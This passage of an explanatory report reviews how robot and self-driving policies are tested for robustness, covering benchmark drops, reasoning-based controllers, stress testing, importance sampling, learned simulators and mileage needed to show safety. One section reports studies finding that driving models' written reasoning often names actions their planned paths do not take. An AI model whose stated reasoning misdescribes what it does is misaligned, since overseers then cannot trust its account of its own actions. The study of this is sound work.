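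Zhou and colleagues tested three robot policies after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the background or the task itself. Policies that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely under both changes, while π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks with moved objects.

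Rewording the instruction did much less harm, though not because the policies understood language well. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still picked up the bottle of salad dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood, and when they put a tin of soup there, it picked up the soup. A policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on also failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

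*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for three policies that scored above 90% on the standard test.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
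| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Policies with almost the same standard score failed in very different ways, partly because they use different cameras. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scored 16.8% when the main camera's viewpoint changed, compared with 59.7% for the version in the table. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so moving the main camera doesn't change its close-up of the gripper.

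Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT without an instruction, and it did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out one object. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero because the policy still tended to reach for the soup. If a scene's layout always indicates the same task in training, the policy can succeed in training without using the instruction.

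Newer policies lose less, but their weak points are similar. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of attempts on standard LIBERO and, without further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 94.9% of variants with new lighting and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but only 65.7% with new camera viewpoints and 60.8% with new starting poses. Ma and colleagues ran each variant once, which is enough to measure the success rate in a category with more than 1,000 variants, but not to tell whether the policy would succeed twice on the same variant.

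### What broader pretraining adds

Training policies on more varied data before fine-tuning helps them cope with changed situations. When Zhou and colleagues gradually moved an object away from its usual place, π0 and OpenVLA stopped working at a displacement of about 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 kept working until about 0.4. π0.5 had more diverse training data than π0, but it is also a larger model.

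In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the ignored instructions to an imbalance in the data. Each demonstration pairs a long series of images and movements with a single sentence, so a network can learn to predict the movements from the images alone. They first trained the part of the model that produces movements without any language, then added the instructions and trained the whole model. On LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and new tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 27% of the time on average, compared with 11% for π0.5.

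Other remedies are also partial. The training method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) made a policy much less sensitive to visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, but left it weak on reworded instructions and new starting poses. In driving, SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, lost more of its success rate on the changed routes than TransFuser++, which does not use one.

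### Reasoning models that operate robots

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In autumn 2026 several groups began using such models to control robots directly. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. At each step the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons in text, and outputs where the gripper should go next. An ordinary controller then moves the arm there.

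The model learned without demonstrations, by reinforcement learning in the LIBERO simulator, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. Tang and colleagues then compared it with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, and all rows after the first come from LIBERO-PRO.

| Test | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
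|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 74.4 | 96.9 |
| Instruction reworded | 73.3 | 95.8 |
| Objects restyled | 60.2 | 96.0 |
| Objects' positions swapped | 57.5 | 20.8 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4 | 0.75 |

π0.5 is far better as long as the movement from the demonstrations is still the right one. When the instruction asks for a different task in a familiar scene, it tends to carry out the old task and almost always fails. The reasoning model loses 17 points and still succeeds more often than not. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would choose π0.5, which would be a mistake for a household robot that has to take new orders in the same kitchen.

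Tang and colleagues took π0.5's scores from earlier publications instead of running it themselves, but a difference of more than 56 points is too large for this to matter much. It is less certain that reasoning caused the difference, because one policy learned by trial and error and the other by imitation, and they issue different kinds of command. The best evidence for reasoning is that the model's success on standard LIBERO fell to 21.9% when the researchers set it to reason briefly. However, they had trained it only at a high reasoning setting, so the drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar setting.

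Reasoning did not make the model less sensitive to visual changes. On LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes affect the images, the reasoning model lost 12.2 points and π0.5 lost 11.2. The reasoning model lost 36.5 points when the arm started in a new pose, so it is sensitive to starting pose, as the older policies are.

Larger general-purpose models can complete some robot tasks without the researchers training them to do so. On standard LIBERO, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 76.2% at their highest reasoning effort. At medium effort, they scored 49.3% and 48.1%. If these models had never practised LIBERO, even the standard tasks were new to them, so Astra's 80.6% is better evidence of generalisation than π0.5's 96.9%.

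Studies on other benchmarks also found GPT-6 Astra to be a capable but uneven robot controller. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts at tasks that require memory, compared with 60.8% for the best policy on the leaderboard, which learned from demonstrations. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports 92% success at following navigation instructions, but the model struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. Direct control used 1.13 billion tokens (units of text) over 50 test cases, about 23 million each.

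Tang and colleagues also tested their model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled in training. The tasks were picking up objects and pushing blocks into line with a set square, and the model had practised both kinds of task during further training in a second simulator. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 7 for the version trained only on LIBERO and none for the original model. This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can carry over to a real machine, but with only 30 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

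The model is also slow. Its reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds before each move on fast hardware, and occasionally more than half a minute. A robot arm can pause that long between moves, but a car at 30 mph travels almost 58 metres in 4.3 seconds.

### Reasoning about rare situations on the road

Driving models that reason need to be faster, and their reasoning is less closely connected to what they do. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) spent two years recording 1,000 unusual situations on real roads for *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, includes accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

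Each planned path gets a score from 0 to 10 based on how it compares with reference paths. A plan like the expert's earns up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4. Leaving the road without crashing earns 1, and crashing earns 0. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06, while the best of three models without reasoning averaged 3.52.

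Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare situations. Their results support this for three of the four driving models with reasoning, but the fourth, AutoVLA, averaged 3.13, below two of the models without reasoning. There is also little evidence that the written reasoning is responsible for the better generalisation. When they hid it from Alpamayo 2's path planner, the average score was practically unchanged at 5.10. When they raised the randomness of the text until it was nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. Alpamayo 2's advantage probably comes from its training data or design.

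The researchers then checked whether the planned path matched the steering and speed changes named in the reasoning. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones, at least one stated action differed from the plan in 50% to 97% of situations. For example, a model might write that it will slow down and move left because the right side of its lane is closed, then plan a path that continues straight at the same speed. The program that extracted the actions from the text probably didn't cause much of this mismatch, since it classified about 99% of English paraphrases correctly.

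When a model's stated actions disagreed with its planned path, the stated actions were usually right. Wagner and colleagues turned the stated actions into a path using a simple model of a car's motion, which raised the average score of eight of the ten models. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, the best planners in the test, whose own paths were better than their stated actions. So an engineer can't use a car's written reasoning to predict what it will do, although making the car follow that reasoning would be worthwhile for most of these models.

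Wagner and colleagues ran these tests in open loop. They found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and a closed-loop driving score, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Closed-loop results for SimLingo also show that generating text does not always help. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly on a standard set of 220 CARLA routes, with and without its text. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%. With a small network they trained to decide at each moment whether to generate text, SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%. Most of the routes were of familiar kinds, so the gain does not show that choosing when to generate text helps on new kinds of route.

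### Why the size of a drop is hard to interpret

Apart from KITScenes LongTail and a few trials on real robots, the evidence above comes from simulators. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that a model which copes with changes in CARLA might still fail on real roads, but argue that coping in CARLA is a necessary first step. It may not be necessary, because CARLA's images look artificial, and a model trained on real streets could do badly on them and still drive well on real roads. The models in *Fail2Drive* learned to drive largely in a simulator with few kinds of object and situation. A robotaxi company has far more varied data, so its cars could lose much more or much less than 22.8%.

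The size of a drop also depends on how severe the changes are, so researchers could report a small loss or a large one depending on the level they choose. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered only the robot's hardware and set-up, for example by twisting a camera mount or wearing down the gripper pads, with 11 kinds of change at five levels of severity. Averaged over eight policies, the success rate was 93.2% with no change, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the most severe.

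The ranking of policies also depends on which changes are tested. X-VLA, one of the eight, had the highest success rate (96.8%) when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong, but one of the three lowest (29.5%) when the main camera moved. Cui and colleagues suggest that it tolerates bad calibration because it outputs a target position for the gripper instead of a movement from the current position. Each new command can then correct the remaining error, whereas errors in successive movements can add up.

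The average drop depends just as much on the mix of changes. Weighting the four categories in *Fail2Drive* equally gives an average drop of about 25% in the combined score. If nine changes in ten were irrelevant objects and the tenth required new behaviour, the average drop would be about 9%. Neither figure describes a real city, because the mix there is unknown. It is safer to use the categories separately, as a guide to what a policy cannot do.

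Difficulty ratings can also depend on which models were available when the ratings were made. *See What Matters* (2026) explains that LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels by how many of four existing models could complete them. A task rated "hard" because those four models failed it may not be hard for a policy with a different camera arrangement.

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. LIBERO-Plus comes with a training set of more than 20,000 successful attempts, so that researchers can study whether training on varied examples improves robustness. According to *StarVLA-α* (2026), the official procedure is to train only on standard LIBERO, and scores are hard to interpret when developers train on anything else. *Fail2Drive*'s rules forbid training on its scenarios but allow pretraining on web data, because Gerstenecker and colleagues think it is impractical to trace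 what those data contain.

Cui and colleagues measured how far this kind of training carries over by comparing OpenVLA-OFT with a model of the same design that had trained on LIBERO-Plus's changes. The extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the main camera moved and from 70.1% to 86.7% when it turned, both changes of the kind the model had trained on. The model with extra training scored higher on LIBERO-Plus, but it did no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the calibration between camera and arm was wrong (66.3% against 67.3%).

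Developers can adapt to a public test without training on it, by keeping whichever design scores best. Testers can slow this down by keeping some of the changes to the test situation secret and replacing them regularly. But a secret list still contains only the changes they thought of, which is one reason to search for failures automatically (see *How can testers find failures that nobody listed?*).

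## How can testers find failures that nobody listed?

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for hazards that arise even though no part has malfunctioned. It divides driving situations into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they make the vehicle dangerous. A pedestrian on a well-lit crossing, where the car reliably brakes, is a known situation that is not hazardous. A type of junction where engineers have seen the car misjudge oncoming traffic is known and hazardous, and they can repair the software or route the car elsewhere. Many unknown situations are harmless because the car would handle them safely. The difficult situations are both unknown and hazardous, as low winter sun would be if nobody had thought of it.

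Developers have to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can repeat a test for a known hazard after each repair, but they have to find an unknown hazard first, and the number found so far doesn't show how many remain. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues write in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* that the standard requires testing with driving scenarios but suggests no practical way to do it well. They add that tests that spread widely cover many cases but can miss the dangerous ones, while tests that concentrate on danger find less varied failures.

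### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing gives a reinforcement learning algorithm control of the system's surroundings and rewards it for causing failures that could plausibly happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a decision problem with these elements:

- State s: everything in the simulator at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft and the internal variables of the software under test.
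- Action x: a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot. A model p(x|s) gives the probability of each disturbance in each state. The algorithm cannot change the system under test.
- Reward: log p(x|s) for each disturbance, plus a large bonus if the run ends in a failure. If it ends without one, the algorithm gets −d instead of the bonus, where d measures how far the run was from failing.
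- Output: the sequence of disturbances in the best run, which engineers can replay.

The penalty −d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000. The logarithms give likelier failures a higher score. Suppose the search finds two ways to make a car hit a cyclist. One needs a single event with probability 0.001, and the other needs three events with probability 0.05 each, which multiply to 0.000125. The logarithm for the single event is −6.9 and those for the three events add up to −9.0, so the search returns the single event. Without the logarithms, the search could return any crash, and it can nearly always produce one by swerving an oncoming car into the system's lane at the last moment.

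Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, so the researchers could not read its internal state. Instead, the algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

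Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data, and ran 2,000 simulations for each. In 18 encounters they found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found none using plain random simulation with the same computing time. In one of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. The pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft.

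With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three pilots were instructed to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this flaw, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs. The search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can find real design faults.

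The starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the algorithm then chose the disturbances, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. The other 82 encounters may have been safe, or the search may have missed their failures.

The same method can compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and rewarded failures that occurred in only one. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 10 in which ACAS X could fail while TCAS did not, and 22 in which the reverse happened. ACAS X was safer overall, but an average would not have shown the 10 encounters where it did worse. A robotaxi company could compare a software update with the previous version this way.

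In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues extended the method to cars. They replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a failure in software that predicts an aircraft's path, in which a curved segment ran about three nautical miles past its intended end.

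### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Finding a failure shows that it can happen, but not how often it will. The simplest way to estimate the frequency is to simulate ordinary traffic n times and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

To estimate the probability of failure with a relative error of 10%, testers need to see about 100 failures. If that probability is one in a million, they need about 100 million simulations.

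Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the simulations from a different distribution, q, in which dangerous events are more common. Each failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much q exaggerates it:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(x_i) · P(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here x_i is everything that happens in run i, P is its probability in ordinary traffic, and I is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/q is the same kind of weight that corrected the day and night images earlier.

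Suppose a car crashes only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens in one run in 1,000, and another vehicle blocks the car's escape, which happens in one in 1,000 of those runs. Then p is one in a million. If testers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half the runs, crashes occur in one run in 2,000, and each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 200,000 runs are then enough to estimate p with a 10% error. If testers also block the escape in half of the runs with hard braking, a quarter of all runs end in a crash, each with a weight of 0.000004. Then 300 runs are enough for the same error.

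The best possible q would produce only failures, but testers could construct it only if they already knew all the failures. A poor q can be worse than ordinary simulation. The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some probability to every failure that can happen under P, and even this is not enough in practice. Suppose the car also crashes in another way, again with probability one in a million, and q makes this crash 100 times rarer than it is in traffic. In 200,000 runs, the testers have only a 0.2% chance of seeing it. They will almost certainly report about half the true crash rate, with no sign of the error in their data.

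### Background traffic trained to cause crashes

Choosing q is much harder in full traffic, where dozens of drivers make a decision every fraction of a second. The weight of a run is the product of P/q over all these decisions. If testers change the probabilities of many decisions, the product varies enormously from run to run, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by changing very few decisions. The vehicles around the car under test normally behave as in recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Every other decision keeps its natural probability, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the weight.

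Such a network is difficult to train by ordinary reinforcement learning because nearly all of the driving contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". In a preliminary experiment, where a network had to make the car crash as often as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to raise the crash rate, while one trained on all the data did not.

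The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. In the last two rows, a real car drove on a test track and reacted to virtual vehicles.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
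| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts exclude the simulations used to train the traffic, although the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining. For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the result against about 234 million ordinary simulations. Cars crashed in 0.3% of the tests with trained traffic, compared with 0.000016% in ordinary traffic, and applying the weights brought the two estimates into agreement. This agreement is strong evidence that the statistics work, but both estimates come from the same simulator.

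The group has since built a wider assessment around this kind of testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines predefined scenarios that cover known hazards, similar to a human driving test, with long drives used to find unknown hazards in simulated traffic that occasionally turns hostile. The traffic runs in an open-source simulator described in *TeraSim* (2025).

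*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of the 14 predefined scenarios. It avoided a collision in all 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but hit the pedestrian in 79% of 33 cases away from one, the kind of situation that led to the Tempe crash. In the long drives, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests also revealed that it could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, problems its developers then fixed. Liu and colleagues note that the system may be well behind commercial ones such as Waymo's, so these figures are weak evidence of how robotaxis perform.

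The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had adjusted the drivers' error rates until the mix of crashes matched real statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it would otherwise be. The errors are also simple. At each moment, a driver has some chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This can produce red-light running and dangerous cut-ins, but not a driver who deliberately blocks the robotaxi.

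Another weakness is that the simulator uses a model of human driving, in place of the car under test, to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. The simulated traffic therefore drives dangerously where a person would be likely to crash. Situations that are hard for the car but not for a person come up no more often in the test than in ordinary traffic. Failures in these situations may be common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is why they included routine driving in the predefined scenarios.

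### Simulators learned from video

In a conventional simulator, programmers have to build each object and the rules for how it moves. A learned world simulator, or world model, is a network trained on recordings to predict what the cameras will show next, given the machine's actions. Testers can therefore use it to run a policy in closed loop.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) built a world simulator from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it would follow the commanded poses of a two-armed robot and keep four camera views consistent. They then compared it with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

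On familiar scenes, the simulated success rates were consistently lower than the real ones, but they correlated strongly with them and ranked the versions accurately. A developer could use them to choose between two versions, but not to predict how often the robot will succeed.

The team created unfamiliar scenes by using an image editor to add a new object to handle, a coloured cloth behind the task or a soft toy as a distraction, then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least and new objects would matter most. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though with only four kinds of change this could be chance. The team also measured ranking errors by comparing each kind of change with any others that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and taking the largest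 difference in real success rate. The average was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any pairs in the wrong order had similar real success rates. Comparing different versions of the policy on new objects was harder, because all of them did badly.

The simulated videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead, much as the robot arms in *LIBERO-Plus* kept reaching for the soup.

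The team then looked for dangerous behaviour in scenes that would be risky to stage. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. Both failures occurred again when the team repeated the scenes with real props. This is the best evidence that such a simulator can find hazards, although two examples don't show how many of its predicted failures are real or how many real ones it misses.

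The simulator also models contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and it sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. Each run lasts only eight seconds, and people scored the videos by hand.

Waymo (2026) has announced a world model for driving, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other road users, describe a scene in words, or convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, the model can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded.

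The announcement gives no figures on how closely simulated drives match real ones. The lidar data need checking most, because ordinary video contains no lidar. Waymo trained the model to apply what it had learned from video to lidar, so the lidar image of an elephant is presumably an extrapolation from objects that Waymo's cars have scanned. If real floodwater reflects the laser differently from the simulated water, a car that passes the simulated test could still fail in a real flood.

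### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Testers choose some scenes at random and run the policy in each of them both in reality and in simulation. They run many more scenes in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

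average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In another 100 scenes tested both ways, it succeeds 72 times in reality and 62 times in simulation. Adding this 10-point difference to the 60% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 70%.

How much this helps depends on how often the simulated and real results agree on the same scene. If they disagree in 14 of the 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 7.7 points, compared with 8.8 for the real trials alone. Running ten thousand simulations would reduce the margin only to about 7.1 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. A more accurate simulator would help more than additional simulations.

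The correction is valid only for the kind of scene that testers sampled. A hundred paired trials on tidy tables cannot correct errors in how the simulator handles broken glass, and testers cannot collect a representative sample of encounters between Waymo's cars and tornadoes.

### Checking answers without knowing the right one

In many tests, nobody knows exactly what the system should do. A fleet may record millions of images without anyone labelling the correct steering angle for each. Metamorphic testing works without these answers by checking whether two outputs are related as they should be, instead of checking each one separately.

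Suppose a policy steers 8° to the left on seeing a photograph of a bend. Testers add artificial rain to the photograph and run the policy again. The road has not moved, so the angle should barely change. If f is the policy, x the original image and r(x) the version with rain, they could require

|f(r(x)) − f(x)| ≤ 2°

If the policy now steers only 1° to the left, it fails the test, even though no one has worked out the correct angle. Testers can repeat this test automatically on every image they have, adding rain, glare or dirt on the lens. The paired routes in *Fail2Drive* use a similar comparison.

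The test detects only inconsistency, so a policy that steers 1° to the left on both the original and the altered input passes, even if that would take the vehicle off the road. The required relation must also hold for correct driving. Rain is a good reason to slow down, so requiring the planned speed to stay the same would count sensible caution as a failure. The test can also reveal a failure in rain only if a tester thought of adding rain.

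### Hiding the novelty from the developers

Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers must verify a learned model before deployment. In a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, evaluators went further and changed the environment mid-test without telling the teams how.

The SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) defines novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or not, in an agent's model of the world. As *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains, a working group in the programme sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. On a road, a new object might be an unfamiliar vehicle, a new rule might be a change in who has priority, and a new goal might be to stop robotaxis for fun, as when pedestrians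 step out in front of them. *NovPhy* (2023), which applies the levels to physical reasoning tasks, argues that they help testers cover a wide range of novelties and identify the kinds on which an agent fails.

Each level also has easy, medium and hard versions. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), these ratings describe how hard the novelty is to cope with, which can differ from how hard it is to notice.

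The evaluators therefore measure how well an agent notices a novelty separately from how well it copes with it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists the percentage of trials in which an agent correctly detects the novelty, the number of encounters it needs to do so, and its performance afterwards. In a simulated mission, an agent earns 1 point for detecting and understanding the novelty, and 0.5 for understanding only enough to abort safely. A similar scale would suit robotaxis, since stopping at the roadside is much better than crashing but still leaves the passenger stranded.

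*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for an agent that plays Monopoly. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents. An independent evaluator, funded separately by DARPA, introduced a change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. The changes were new classes of things, new attributes of familiar things, or new ways of representing the game.

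| Hidden change | Detected (%) | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 |
| New class, easy | 40.0 | 71.1 |
| New class, medium | 46.7 | 64.9 |
| New class, hard | 48.0 | 28.9 |
| New attribute, easy | 90.3 | 70.5 |
| New attribute, medium | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| New attribute, hard | 75.0 | 61.5 |
| New representation, easy | 52.0 | 75.0 |
| New representation, medium | 32.0 | 78.1 |
| New representation, hard | 32.0 | 81.6 |

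The agent detected more of the novelties than its best competitor in every category except one, where they tied. But detecting more novelties did not mean winning more games. With hard new classes, the agent detected the change in almost half the trials but won only 29% of games, barely more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. The best competitor detected only 24% of these changes and won 43% of games. With hard new representations, the agent usually missed the change and won more games than normal.

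A good score after a hidden change is therefore weak evidence that an agent has adapted. Some changes make the game easier, which may explain the 94%, and others hardly matter. To measure adaptation, testers would also need the score of an agent that keeps playing as it did before the change.

These results are from 2021 and involve a board game, so they don't show how a current driving policy would respond to novelty. But the protocol would transfer to driving. An outside body could keep a set of changes secret, introduce one partway through a long simulated drive, and record whether the car detected it and how it responded.

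### What a search cannot reach

All these methods search only the possibilities that someone has defined. The simulated aircraft in the ACAS X tests had perfect sensors, so no search could have found a collision caused by a false radar reading. Feng and colleagues divide driving scenarios into six layers, including road geometry, temporary changes, moving objects and weather, but they varied only the geometry and the moving objects. Their tests could not have found a failure caused by roadworks or fog, though they think other layers could be added with enough recorded data.

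*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes the same restriction, observing that searches for failures often adjust only a few hand-picked variables and that methods for estimating rare events commonly assume simplified traffic models. Its method searches directly over the paths of other road users and penalises those that stray too far from normal driving. This allows many more kinds of interaction, but only between road users. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), statistical safety assessments typically need fully specified prior probabilities, detailed data or a validated simulator.

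Feng Guo, a data scientist quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), asks how testers can choose cases that represent "the entire space of scenarios you can possibly encounter". A statistician can choose such cases once someone has described the space, but the unknown hazards in ISO 21448 include situations nobody has described.

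Learned simulators let testers try a much larger range of scenarios, since an engineer can add an elephant to a scene without building a model of one. Someone still has to think of adding it, but testers can leave part of that work to a language model. The Gemini Robotics Team used one to filter its generated safety scenarios. The tests then depend less on one engineer's imagination and more on what the models learned in training.

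Importance sampling cannot account for events that the simulator cannot produce, just as reweighting could not make up for missing night images. The estimated failure rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic but may be far too low for real traffic. Developers have to drive real miles to measure the difference, and *How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?* covers how many.

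## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

### Counting miles without a death

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A robotaxi company might want to show, through test driving alone, that its cars kill no more people per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show this.

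Let F be the probability of a fatal failure in one mile. If F is the same for every mile and the miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is (1 − F)^n. A clean record is convincing if cars no safer than human drivers would probably not have achieved it. For a confidence level C, n has to be large enough that such cars have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

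(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the required distance is −2.996 divided by −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. For any small F, the required distance in miles at 95% confidence is close to three divided by F.

The 95% means that cars as dangerous as human drivers, or worse, would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the cars are safe. Many safer cars would fail too. Cars with half the human death rate have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars with a tenth of that rate have a 74% chance. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

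Kalra and Paddock also considered less severe failures and questions that take more testing to answer. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence in each case. The mileage in the last row also gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
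| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

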